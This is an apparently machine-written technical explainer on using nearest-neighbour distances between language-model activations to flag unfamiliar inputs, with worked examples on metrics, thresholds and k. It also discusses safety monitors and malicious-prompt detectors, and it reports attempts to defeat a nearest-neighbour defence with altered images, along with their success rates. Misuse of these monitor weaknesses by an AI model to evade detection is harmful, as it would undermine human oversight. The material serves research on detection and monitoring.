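# Nearest-neighbour distance to known activations as a signal of unfamiliar inputs to language models

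## Unfamiliar inputs, activations and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing that an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the inputs its operators had in mind. One method uses activations, the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each input. Operators store the activations of inputs they consider ordinary, and a program measures how far each new input's activation lies from the nearest stored ones. A large distance suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) argued for the method on image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, and Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tried it on a pre-trained language model in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*. One advantage is that nobody has to collect examples of unfamiliar inputs beforehand.

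Much the same work is also called anomaly detection, novelty detection or open-set recognition. Researchers often use these names interchangeably, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They cite a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "appear to deviate markedly" from the rest, and note that it doesn't specify the space in which to measure deviation or how large a deviation must be to count as marked. Activations provide one such space. Deciding how large a deviation must be requires a threshold, and most of the difficulty in interpreting published results comes from that threshold.

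### One prompt inside a transformer

Suppose a passenger types "Can I move my flight to Sunday?" to an airline's assistant that runs on a transformer, the design behind most large language models. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt might give eight. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vector for "Sunday" does not yet reflect that the prompt is about a flight.

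The layers change that. A layer is one round of processing, and a large model has dozens of them. Each has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one token take in information from the vectors at earlier tokens, so that "Sunday" can pick up its connection with a flight. A feed-forward network then works on each vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, a step that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives as

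h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output,

where h(ℓ) is the vector at one token after layer ℓ. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the final token and multiplies it by a matrix, which yields a probability for every possible next token.

An activation here is the vector that a layer produces for a token. The passenger's question has eight tokens, so a model with thirty layers produces 240 activations for it. The term also covers the average of one layer's eight vectors, which is a single vector for the whole prompt. A text embedding is also one vector per input, but it usually comes from a separate model built for comparing texts, so distances between embeddings reflect how that model represents the input.

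Distance between activations is informative because the model's later steps depend mostly on those activations. After the last layer, the next-token probabilities depend only on the final vector, so two prompts with the same final vector get the same prediction, and a small enough difference in the vector changes the prediction only slightly. In earlier layers, a single token's vector determines the prediction less completely, because attention still brings in information from other tokens.

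Conversely, inputs that the model treats alike tend to end up close together, but this has to be checked. Uppaal and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, places texts from different datasets in clearly separate clusters without any further training. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, studied a more recent model, Gemma 2 2B. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses an activation as a short list of active features, to compare the strongest features of pairs of inputs from one domain. The overlap was low in the early layers, rose in the middle ones and fell again towards the end, where the vectors become more specific to the individual input. As Shaheen and Mendelson acknowledge, this overlap alone does not establish that the shared features belong to the domain, because some features are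 active on nearly all inputs.

A model can also give very different inputs similar activations if its training never required it to tell them apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The dogs' activations fell largely among those of the cats, and a distance score detected the dogs barely better than chance. Their criticism concerns classifiers trained on a fixed set of labels. It is probably weaker for language models, because learning to predict text of every sort encourages them to encode many more distinctions. But a distance can still reflect only the differences that the activations encode.

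### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

The stored activations form the reference set. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the reference set, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, if it comes from a different one. Because only the source matters, a flight request full of typing errors is still in-distribution if the airline's passengers regularly send such requests, even if its activation lies far from its neighbours.

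Older work judged inputs against the model's training data. That made sense for an image classifier with 50,000 labelled training pictures, all of them available to researchers. Large language models train on a vast mixture of web text, so the boundary between ID and OOD "became blurry", as Shaheen and Mendelson note. Users usually can't inspect that mixture. Training datasets are also growing larger and more opaque, according to *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026), a paper on the separate problem of inferring whether a model saw a given text in training. Researchers can avoid these problems by training their own model on known data, though they can't do this with a commercial assistant. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a small model from scratch on synthetic children's stories that should contain no misspellings, then inserted typing errors, which were therefore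 new to the model.

Studies of language models mostly define familiarity by the task at hand. Uppaal and colleagues define their ID data as the dataset of interest, not the pre-training data, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), does the same for large pre-trained models. The airline's model may have been trained on many film reviews and handle them well, but a film review is still unfamiliar if the reference set holds only flight requests. Adding film reviews to the reference set would make the same input familiar without changing the model.

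Inputs can be unfamiliar in different ways. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the properties of a text into semantic features, which bear on the label a classifier should give it, and background features, which are independent of the label. In a review, words of praise are semantic, while the vocabulary of films or books is background. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift because "beautifully" still signals approval but the vocabulary around it changes. A change of style is also a background shift, as is a change of language if the request stays the same. A semantic shift introduces a class of input that the system has no answer for, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking assistant. Li and colleagues use "covariate shift" for changes that preserve the label.

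The voucher request resembles the familiar requests in setting and wording, and researchers call such unfamiliar inputs near-OOD. Far-OOD inputs, such as a page of tax law sent to the airline, differ in both subject and style. Shaheen and Mendelson build their near-OOD tests by splitting a single dataset by topic or intent, with some classes as ID and the rest as OOD. Their far-OOD tests use one dataset as ID and others as OOD.

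### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a score, here a distance, and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold that an operator picks. The ten inputs below have invented scores. Five come from the same source as the airline's reference set and five do not.

| Input | Source | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight to Rome | ID | 0.20 |
| Ask for a later departure | ID | 0.25 |
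| Move the return to Sunday | ID | 0.30 |
| Add a second passenger | ID | 0.35 |
| Ask for a meal voucher | OOD, near miss | 0.40 |
| Book a flight to Rome, in Finnish | OOD, new language | 0.55 |
| Flight request full of typing errors | ID | 0.60 |
| Question about tax law | OOD, new topic | 0.70 |
| Film review | OOD, new topic | 0.80 |
| Page of computer code | OOD, new topic | 0.90 |

With the threshold at 0.65, the detector catches three of the five unfamiliar inputs and raises no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.50 also catches the Finnish request but wrongly flags the misspelt one, and no threshold classifies all ten inputs correctly.

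The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random ID input, and it summarises the ranking without requiring a threshold. The table has 25 such pairs. The misspelt flight request scores above both the voucher request and the Finnish one, so two pairs are in the wrong order and the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

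An AUROC applies to a particular pair of sources and depends heavily on the kind of shift between them. Arora and colleagues compared two detectors that don't use distance: perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and the confidence of a classifier. When short film reviews were ID and longer ones OOD, a background shift, perplexity scored 0.979 and confidence 0.662. On news stories from unseen categories, a semantic shift, perplexity scored 0.602 and confidence 0.789.

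The other common figure is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, which is calculated in two ways. Sun and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs, then count the share of unfamiliar ones that are also accepted. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats harmful prompts as the unfamiliar class, sets the threshold to catch 95% of them, and reports the share of safe prompts flagged. The table has only five inputs of each kind, so 95% has to mean all five. Accepting every familiar input puts the threshold just above 0.60, which lets through the voucher request and the Finnish one, so FPR95 is 40%. Catching every unfamiliar input puts the threshold at 0.40, which flags one of the five familiar inputs, so FPR95 is 20%. Lower is better in both cases, but the first figure measures missed unfamiliar inputs and the second measures false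 alarms on familiar ones.

Both conventions for FPR95 are in wide use. Uppaal and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs let through, as do Lu and colleagues. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) count false alarms in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, and Arora and colleagues report the same quantity as a "false alarm rate". The conventions differ because some papers treat familiar inputs as the positive class and others treat unfamiliar inputs as positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) warn in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that FPR95 figures from papers using different conventions are different metrics. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

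An operator needs only familiar inputs to find the threshold that accepts 95% of them. Finding the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs requires a sample of unfamiliar inputs, and the threshold will change with the sample. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that benchmarks often let the threshold vary in this way, whereas a deployed system must use one threshold for all inputs. They fixed the threshold of ODIN, a confidence-based detector for images, so that it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar pictures. It then missed 4% of the unfamiliar pictures in one test set, 11% in another and 51% in a third, even though the AUROC on the third set was 0.90.

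The false-alarm rate can also change from one set of ordinary inputs to another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested several monitors, again not distance scores, with thresholds set to flag 1% of a pool of 10,000 ordinary chat openings. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second pool of ordinary chats from a different collection.

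Even a steady false-alarm rate of 1% is high when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches all of these but also raises an alarm on 1% of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags all 100 unfamiliar ones and 999 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so only about 9% of its 1,099 alarms are real. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about detecting break-ins to computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector.

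The effect is weaker for more common events, but it still matters. A worked example in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, assumes that 8 in every 100 queries are malicious and that a detector is right 90% of the time on both malicious and harmless queries. It flags about 7 malicious queries and 9 harmless ones, so only 44% of its alarms are real. AUROC and FPR95 don't reflect this effect because neither depends on how common the two classes are. False alarms do less harm if they trigger a second automatic check than if they block a customer. But the usual threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so it raises false alarms on the other 5%. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, 100,000 inputs produce 4,995 false alarms and at most 100 real ones.

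## How the nearest-neighbour score is computed

The airline table used invented distances. Computing real ones requires one pass through the model, a list of stored vectors and a search through that list. Sun and colleagues developed the procedure below for image classifiers, but it can be applied to other inputs.

1. Run every familiar input through the model and keep one activation for each. Sun and colleagues take the activation just before a classifier's output. For the airline's assistant it could be the average of one layer's token vectors.
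2. Divide each activation by its length, so that every stored vector has length 1.
3. Put a new input through the same two steps and measure the straight-line distance from its vector to every stored one.
4. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest as the score.
5. Raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold, which comes from familiar inputs alone.

In symbols, if φ(x) is the activation of input x, the scaled vector is z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖, and the score is

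rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where the double bars stand for length and z₍ₖ₎ is the stored vector that is k-th closest to z. The operator picks k. With k = 1 the score is simply the distance to the nearest neighbour.

After scaling, all the vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1 and differ only in direction. Two vectors at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart, so every distance is between 0 and 2. Sun and colleagues found this step essential. In their network, familiar images tended to produce longer activations than unfamiliar ones, and two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, scaling lowered FPR95 (here the share of unfamiliar images let through) by 61 percentage points, to 38.5%. Without scaling, nearly all the unfamiliar images must have been let through, which is worse than the 95% expected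 from guessing.

Ready-made software may not scale the activations. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.knn* describes the detector as an implementation of the 2022 paper, but the code fixes k at 1 and includes no scaling, so users have to do it themselves.

### A worked example on a circle

In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, so an angle describes each vector. Suppose the reference set has five vectors, at 0, 10, 20, 90 and 100 degrees, and two new inputs are at 15 and 55 degrees. The table gives their scores. It also gives the score of each reference vector against the other four, leaving out the vector itself because its distance to itself is zero.

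| Vector | Role | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | reference | 0.174 | 0.347 |
| 10° | reference | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| 20° | reference | 0.174 | 0.347 |
| 90° | reference | 0.174 | 1.147 |
| 100° | reference | 0.174 | 1.286 |
| 15° | new | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 55° | new | 0.601 | 0.601 |

With k = 1, the detector works well. Every reference vector has a neighbour 10 degrees away, at a distance of 0.174. The input at 15 degrees is less than 0.174 from its nearest neighbour, while the input at 55 degrees is more than three times that distance from its nearest neighbour.

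With k = 2, the new inputs' scores stay the same, since each input lies midway between two reference vectors. The scores of the reference vectors at 90 and 100 degrees rise, because each has only one close neighbour and its second neighbour is the vector at 20 degrees, on the other side of the gap. Their scores are now about twice that of the input at 55 degrees, so any threshold low enough to reject that input also rejects both reference vectors.

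If the three vectors were flight requests in English and the pair were requests in Finnish, the stored Finnish requests would look stranger than an input that resembles neither group. To avoid this, k must be smaller than the smallest group the operator wants to count as familiar. A new Finnish request at 95 degrees would still score 0.087 at k = 2, because its two nearest neighbours would be the stored Finnish requests. At k = 3 it would score 1.218 and also look remote.

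### Choosing k

When k is small, a few mistakes in the reference set can make an unfamiliar input look familiar. Suppose the set mistakenly includes an unfamiliar input at 57 degrees. The input at 55 degrees now has a neighbour 2 degrees away, and at k = 1 its score falls from 0.601 to 0.035, which makes it look more familiar than the input at 15 degrees. At k = 2 its score stays at 0.601. So k should be larger than any cluster of mistaken inputs and smaller than the smallest familiar group. If a cluster of mistaken inputs is as large as a familiar group, no choice of k can distinguish the two.

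*Beyond Known Fakes* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, tried values of k from 1 to 50. Accuracy was stable from k = 10 upwards and poor only at k = 1, because some fakes lay close to outliers in the reference set. But Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, found that two neighbours usually worked best on their images, by a small margin. They averaged the squared distances to the k nearest neighbours instead of using the distance to the k-th. Sun and colleagues compared the k-th distance with an average over k neighbours and found little difference in performance.

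Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They chose 200 for CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images in each of 100 classes, and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they stored only 1% of the ImageNet pictures, the best k fell to 10, so k as a share of the reference set matters more than k itself.

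The ImageNet value seems to break the rule from the circle, because each class has only about 1,000 training images. It probably works because many ImageNet classes resemble one another. For a photograph of one breed of dog, the nearest neighbours outside its own class are photographs of other breeds, which are not far away. A class with no similar classes would lack this protection, as would a rare but legitimate kind of request to an assistant.

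Sun and colleagues chose k using a validation procedure from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich that relies on artificial unfamiliar images, such as noise. They call their method independent of unfamiliar data, but this is true only of the threshold. Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assumed that no such examples would be available and used k = 1 for their main comparisons.

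The choice of k may not matter much if the reference set is clean. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, compared k = 1, 10 and 100 on radar images of vehicles and did not consider the differences significant. But on 114 images taken from a steeper angle than the reference images, raising k from 1 to 100 lowered the share flagged by 6 to 17 percentage points in all four networks they examined.

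### Setting the threshold

In the threshold rule given by Rainey and colleagues, the operator picks a tolerable false-alarm rate α, computes the k-th nearest-neighbour distance of each of the n reference vectors and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. The threshold is the distance in position (1 − α)n, rounded down. With 1,000 reference vectors and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance.

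On the circle, α = 5% gives position 4 of 5. With k = 1, the threshold is 0.174, so the detector accepts the input at 15 degrees and flags the one at 55 degrees. With k = 2, the threshold is 1.147, and the detector accepts both.

Rainey and colleagues set α at 1%. On 10,000 further simulated radar images of the same kind as the reference images, the detector flagged between 1.0% and 1.7%, depending on the network and on k, so the false alarm rate was at or slightly above the target. Some excess is unsurprising if the reference vectors come from a network's own training data, since training may have packed them more tightly than the vectors of new inputs of the same kind. An operator can avoid this by holding back some familiar inputs and setting the threshold from their distances to the reference set.

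Setting a low false-alarm rate also requires many familiar inputs. With 1,000 of them and α = 1%, only ten distances lie above the threshold. If a dozen of the 1,000 are strays that belong to no familiar group, the threshold will fall among the strays' distances, and the detector will accept as familiar any new input that is no more isolated than they are. To remove strays, Bergman and colleagues first score every stored image against the rest and, in their experiments, discard the half with the largest distances.

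### What the distance says about density

A short distance means that stored vectors crowd around the new one. Statisticians use this to estimate density, meaning how likely inputs are to fall near a given point. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, describe the method. Draw a ball around z that just reaches its k-th neighbour. The ball holds k of the n stored vectors, and dividing the share k/n by the ball's volume gives the density. Volume grows as the radius raised to the power of the dimension d, so

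estimated density at z = k / (c · n · rₖ(z)^d),

where c depends only on d. (Zhao and Lai use k − 1 in place of k, which makes the estimate nearly unbiased.) For vectors on the surface of a sphere, d is one less than the number of entries in each vector. On the circle d is 1. Leaving out c, the estimate with k = 1 is 1/(5 × 0.087), or 2.3, at 15 degrees and 0.33 at 55 degrees.

For a given k and n, a larger distance always means a lower estimated density, so a threshold on distance is equivalent to a threshold on estimated density. In high dimensions, though, the density estimates are usable only for ranking inputs. The ImageNet activations of Sun and colleagues have 2,048 entries, which makes d equal to 2,047, so a 1% increase in distance lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 700 million.

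Zhao and Lai also work out how fast the estimate improves with more data. If the true density is smooth and stays above some minimum within a bounded region, the total error is at most a constant times

(k/n)^(1/d) + 1/√k.

The first term arises because the density is not uniform inside the ball, and it shrinks with the ball. The second is sampling noise, which a larger k averages out. With a million stored vectors, k = 1,000 and d = 2,047, the second term is 0.03 but the first is 0.997, and adding more data hardly lowers it. With d = 10, the first term would be 0.50. The bound is therefore of little use unless activations vary in far fewer directions than they have entries, which is plausible but has to be measured.

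The estimate is also least accurate where the density is low, which is where unfamiliar inputs lie. The ball there is large and includes regions quite unlike its centre. A detector can tolerate this error as long as the estimated density is still lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Bahri and colleagues prove that the distance ranks two points correctly if their densities differ by enough, but the theorem requires a very large k. For 50,000 stored vectors in one dimension, at 95% confidence, k must be roughly 38,000. Their main comparisons use k = 1, so the evidence that the score works in practice is empirical.

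Theorem 6.1 in the paper by Sun and colleagues connects the distance threshold to Bayes' rule. Let ε be the share of incoming inputs that are unfamiliar, and let f and g be the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The probability that an input at z is familiar is

(1 − ε) f(z) / [(1 − ε) f(z) + ε g(z)].

Nobody knows g in advance. Sun and colleagues assume that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly, with a constant density g₀, over the whole region where f is below some cutoff, and that they never occur where f is above it. Under this assumption, flagging every input whose estimated probability of being familiar is below a chosen level β is the same as flagging every input whose k-th nearest-neighbour distance is above

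[(1 − β)(1 − ε) k / (β · ε · c · n · g₀)]^(1/d).

The theorem gives no error rate, because its proof uses estimated densities throughout and sets the cutoff on f to the value that makes the two rules agree. Operators also can't calculate the threshold from the formula, since they don't know ε or g₀. In practice, they set it to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

The assumption about g matters most because it excludes unfamiliar inputs in crowded regions. Li and colleagues found such a case in dogs whose activations lay among those of cats. If the activations of meal-voucher requests lie among those of flight requests, the theorem does not cover the voucher requests and the distance will not show that they are unfamiliar.

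### Earlier detectors

Sun and colleagues say their study is the first to show that nearest-neighbour distance works for out-of-distribution detection, but the main parts of the method are older. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) described a similar method, intended for self-driving cars, in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. They converted each activation from a layer near a classifier's output into a pattern of ones and zeros, with a one for each number above zero. For every class, they stored the patterns of all correctly classified training images. A new image triggered a warning if its pattern differed from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than γ positions. This is a nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1, where the distance is the number of differing positions.

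In their tests on handwritten digits, a higher tolerance γ made the monitor's warnings more reliable, but the monitor caught fewer of the network's errors. The network misclassified 1.19% of validation images. With γ = 0, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and 10.7% of those were misclassified, so it caught about 69% of the errors. With γ = 2, it flagged only 0.6% of the images, and 31.7% of those were misclassified, so it caught about 16% of the errors.

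*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses the neighbours' labels instead of their distances. At each layer of a classifier, the method finds the 75 training images whose activations are closest in direction to those of the new image. It then computes a "nonconformity" for each possible label, which is the number of neighbours, across all layers, that have a different label. If an image's neighbours are all sevens, the nonconformity of "seven" is zero.

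The method judges whether a count is high by comparing it with counts from a calibration set of several hundred labelled images not used in training. The p-value of a label is the share of calibration images whose nonconformity, for their true label, is at least as large as the new image's nonconformity for the label being tested. The method predicts the label with the largest p-value and reports that value as the prediction's credibility. Papernot and Frosst explain in *How to know when machine learning does not know* that the calibration set establishes how much agreement among neighbours to expect before trusting a prediction.

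On unfamiliar images, credibility was much lower than the classifier's own confidence. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 33% on pictures of letters, but an average credibility of 6%. A network trained on house numbers and shown animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 52% and an average credibility of 15%. Papernot and McDaniel also tried to defeat the method by altering images until their first-layer activations matched those of another class. They succeeded with 70% of house numbers and 20% of handwritten digits, though the altered images often looked ambiguous to people too.

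Checking only whether the neighbours' labels agree can miss an isolated input. Suppose the circle's vectors at 0, 10 and 20 degrees are labelled A and the other two are labelled B. An input at 270 degrees is at least 90 degrees from all five, yet its three nearest neighbours are all labelled A. Papernot and McDaniel rely on disagreement between layers to detect such inputs. Labels are also often unavailable for a language model, since stored ordinary requests may not be sorted into classes.

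The calibration step also works for distances and needs no labels. If 12 of 1,000 held-back familiar inputs are at least as far from the reference set as a new input, the new input has a p-value of 0.012. Flagging inputs with p-values below 0.05 is practically the same as using the 95% threshold.

By 2021 researchers were using the distance itself on the inner layers of classifiers. Bahri and colleagues divided each layer's distance by its average over the reference set, so that layers with large distances would not dominate, and then averaged the results across layers. In the circle example with k = 1, this division turns a distance of 0.087 into 0.5 and a distance of 0.601 into 3.5. For a network trained on pictures of clothing and shown Japanese characters, the score's AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.67 for the network's confidence. When the familiar images were house numbers and the unfamiliar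 ones were photographs of animals and vehicles, the score's AUROC was 0.72, below the 0.82 for confidence. The score did better than confidence there only after they changed the network's training to draw images of the same class closer together.

### The 2022 image experiments

Sun and colleagues found the same dependence on training. They compared networks given ordinary training, which rewards only the correct label, with networks given contrastive training, which also pulls the activations of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. For ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 network and four sets of unfamiliar images whose categories didn't overlap with ImageNet's: one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures.

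With contrastive training, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 38.5% and an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 63.2% and 0.801 for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from a class average in units of the spread in each direction. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the Mahalanobis detector's assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, which becomes less realistic as the number of classes grows. A statistical test on their activations rejected that assumption.

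With ordinary training, the results were mixed. The nearest-neighbour score still had the lowest average FPR95, at 54.7%, but the energy score, which comes from the classifier's raw outputs and needs no stored data, had a better AUROC, 0.862 against 0.844. The nearest-neighbour score's lead in FPR95 came entirely from the textures, where it missed 11% of unfamiliar pictures and the energy score missed 54%. The energy score had a lower FPR95 on each of the other three sets, averaging 60% against 69%.

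Results on the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures were similar. With ordinary training, the average FPR95 over five unfamiliar sets was 29.2% for the nearest-neighbour score and 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis detector did better on three of the five sets but very badly on the other two. With contrastive training, the nearest-neighbour average fell to 11.1%. However, it was 38.8% when the unfamiliar pictures came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes but the same style, so near-OOD inputs remained hard even in the most favourable setting.

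Another of these tests is closer to language models because it used a transformer, in this case a vision transformer with ordinary training. The nearest-neighbour score beat Mahalanobis distance on all four ImageNet test sets. On plants and animals, FPR95 was 7% for the nearest-neighbour score and 18% for Mahalanobis distance. On one of the scene collections, it was 48% and 81%.

The advantage over Mahalanobis distance did not hold in later work. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested both methods on 44 ImageNet models and five unfamiliar datasets. The average FPR95 was 48.9% for the nearest-neighbour score and 42.5% for the plain Mahalanobis detector. Scaling the activations to unit length, as the nearest-neighbour score already does, lowered the Mahalanobis average to 34.9%. On one of the models, a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, the plain Mahalanobis detector accepted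 95.5% of unfamiliar pictures, compared with 47.0% for nearest neighbours and 44.5% for the scaled Mahalanobis detector.

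## Choosing the activations: layer, token, scaling and dimension

The image networks in those comparisons produce one activation per picture just before their output. A language model produces one per token per layer, so longer prompts yield more of them. A nearest-neighbour search needs a single fixed-length vector per input, so the operator has to decide which tokens and layers to use and how to scale the result. These decisions can change the error rate more than the choice of distance measure.

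### Last token or average, prompt or response

In most large language models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The vector at "Can" is therefore the same for every prompt that begins with that word, whether the prompt goes on to ask about a flight or tax law. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector of malicious prompts, uses this vector. It finds the stored activations closest in direction at each layer, but its score is the share of those neighbours labelled "malicious", not their distance.

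The last token's vector also depends on how the prompt ends. "Sunday?" and "Sunday, please" end in different tokens, and the model uses the vector there to predict what comes next, so part of the distance between the two prompts is unrelated to their subject. Chat software usually appends the same marker to every prompt, which removes much of this variation. An average over all tokens depends less on the ending, but it includes vectors the model computed before it reached the informative words. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such averages to train classifiers on labelled examples.

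The operator can read activations from the prompt or from the response. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) read them at the last token of the prompt, so their monitor can stop the model before it writes anything. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) read them at the last token of the response. This requires waiting for the full response and including responses in the reference set, but the activation can then reflect a strange answer to an ordinary prompt.

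### What averaging can erase

Suppose replacing an ordinary token in a 200-token prompt with an unusual one moves that token's vector by 10 units. If the other 199 vectors stay the same, the average moves by only 0.05 units. Averaging often dilutes the signal less than this in practice, because attention passes information about the unusual token to later ones, but this isn't guaranteed.

Averaging over tokens can also cancel out the differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows this with invented two-token sequences in which each token has a two-dimensional vector. The tokens lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar sequences, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in unfamiliar ones. Both kinds of sequence average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

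AP-OOD (the first two letters stand for attention pooling) replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns the weights from familiar inputs. For an input with token vectors z₁, …, z_S and a learned vector w, the weight of token s is

aₛ = exp(β w·zₛ) / [exp(β w·z₁) + … + exp(β w·z_S)],

and the pooled vector is z̄ = a₁z₁ + … + a_S z_S. Tokens that point in the direction of w get more weight, and β sets how much more. The method applies the same weighting to all the tokens of all the familiar inputs together, which gives a reference vector μ. With M learned vectors w₁, …, w_M, each with its own z̄ and μ, the distance is

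d² = (w₁·z̄₁ − w₁·μ₁)² + … + (w_M·z̄_M − w_M·μ_M)².

If β = 0, every token has the same weight and z̄ is the ordinary average. If there are also as many learned vectors as entries in an activation, and all inputs have the same length, the distance is Mahalanobis distance.

In the two-token example with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, a familiar sequence has w·z equal to 2 for one token and −2 for the other, so the weights are 0.98 and 0.02. The pooled vector is (0.96, 0.96), and its product with w is 1.93. The reference vector gives the same value, so the distance is zero. In an unfamiliar sequence, w·z is 0 for both tokens, the pooled vector is (0, 0), and the squared distance is 1.93², or 3.7. Hofmann and colleagues ran this example with tokens weighted by their closeness to w instead of by w·z, which works better in low dimensions. Training on familiar sequences alone placed w at one of the two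 familiar token positions, and the detector separated familiar from unfamiliar sequences perfectly.

Training reduces the distances of familiar inputs and includes a penalty that stops the learned vectors from shrinking to zero, which would give every input a distance of zero. The language model does not change. In the main experiments, Hofmann and colleagues trained AP-OOD on 100,000 familiar inputs.

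A nearest-neighbour search over single tokens would also work on the two-token example, because each unfamiliar token is about 2 units from the nearest familiar position. But it would need to store a vector for every token, or 20 million vectors for 100,000 prompts of 200 tokens each. It would also miss a sequence with both tokens near (1, 1), because each token is familiar and only the combination is new. The plain average would easily detect that sequence, but AP-OOD with the single vector w = (1, 1) would miss it, which is one reason to learn many vectors.

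Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on summarisation and translation. For summarisation they used PEGASUS, whose encoder reads an article and whose decoder writes the summary, fine-tuned on BBC news. The unfamiliar texts came from CNN and the Daily Mail, 38 other news publications, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. For translation they trained an English-to-French model and tested it on eight other collections, including legal, medical and religious texts and film subtitles. In the table, "input" means the encoder's activations and "output" the decoder's. Each cell gives the average AUROC followed by FPR95, which here is the share of unfamiliar texts accepted.

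| Detector | Summarisation, input | Summarisation, output | Translation, input | Translation, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, plain average | 0.80 / 61% | 0.88 / 39% | 0.71 / 80% | 0.74 / 81% |
| Mahalanobis, plain average | 0.88 / 40% | 0.86 / 42% | 0.71 / 80% | 0.71 / 84% |
| AP-OOD | 0.99 / 5% | 0.96 / 16% | 0.75 / 75% | 0.77 / 70% |
| Perplexity | – | 0.64 / 63% | – | 0.72 / 77% |

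The gain on summarisation is largest where the unfamiliar texts are most like the familiar ones. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are news like the BBC's, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.54 on the encoder's activations and accepted 99% of the articles. AP-OOD had an AUROC of 0.97 and accepted 13%. Moving from input to output activations helped the nearest-neighbour detector, hardly affected Mahalanobis distance and made AP-OOD worse, so neither was better for all three methods.

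Every detector was weak on translation. AP-OOD had the best averages, but the nearest-neighbour detector had a higher AUROC on output activations for three of the eight collections (software, legal and medical texts). Perplexity was much more competitive than on summarisation. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the perplexity of the output is more informative for translation because a sentence has few acceptable translations, whereas an article has many acceptable summaries.

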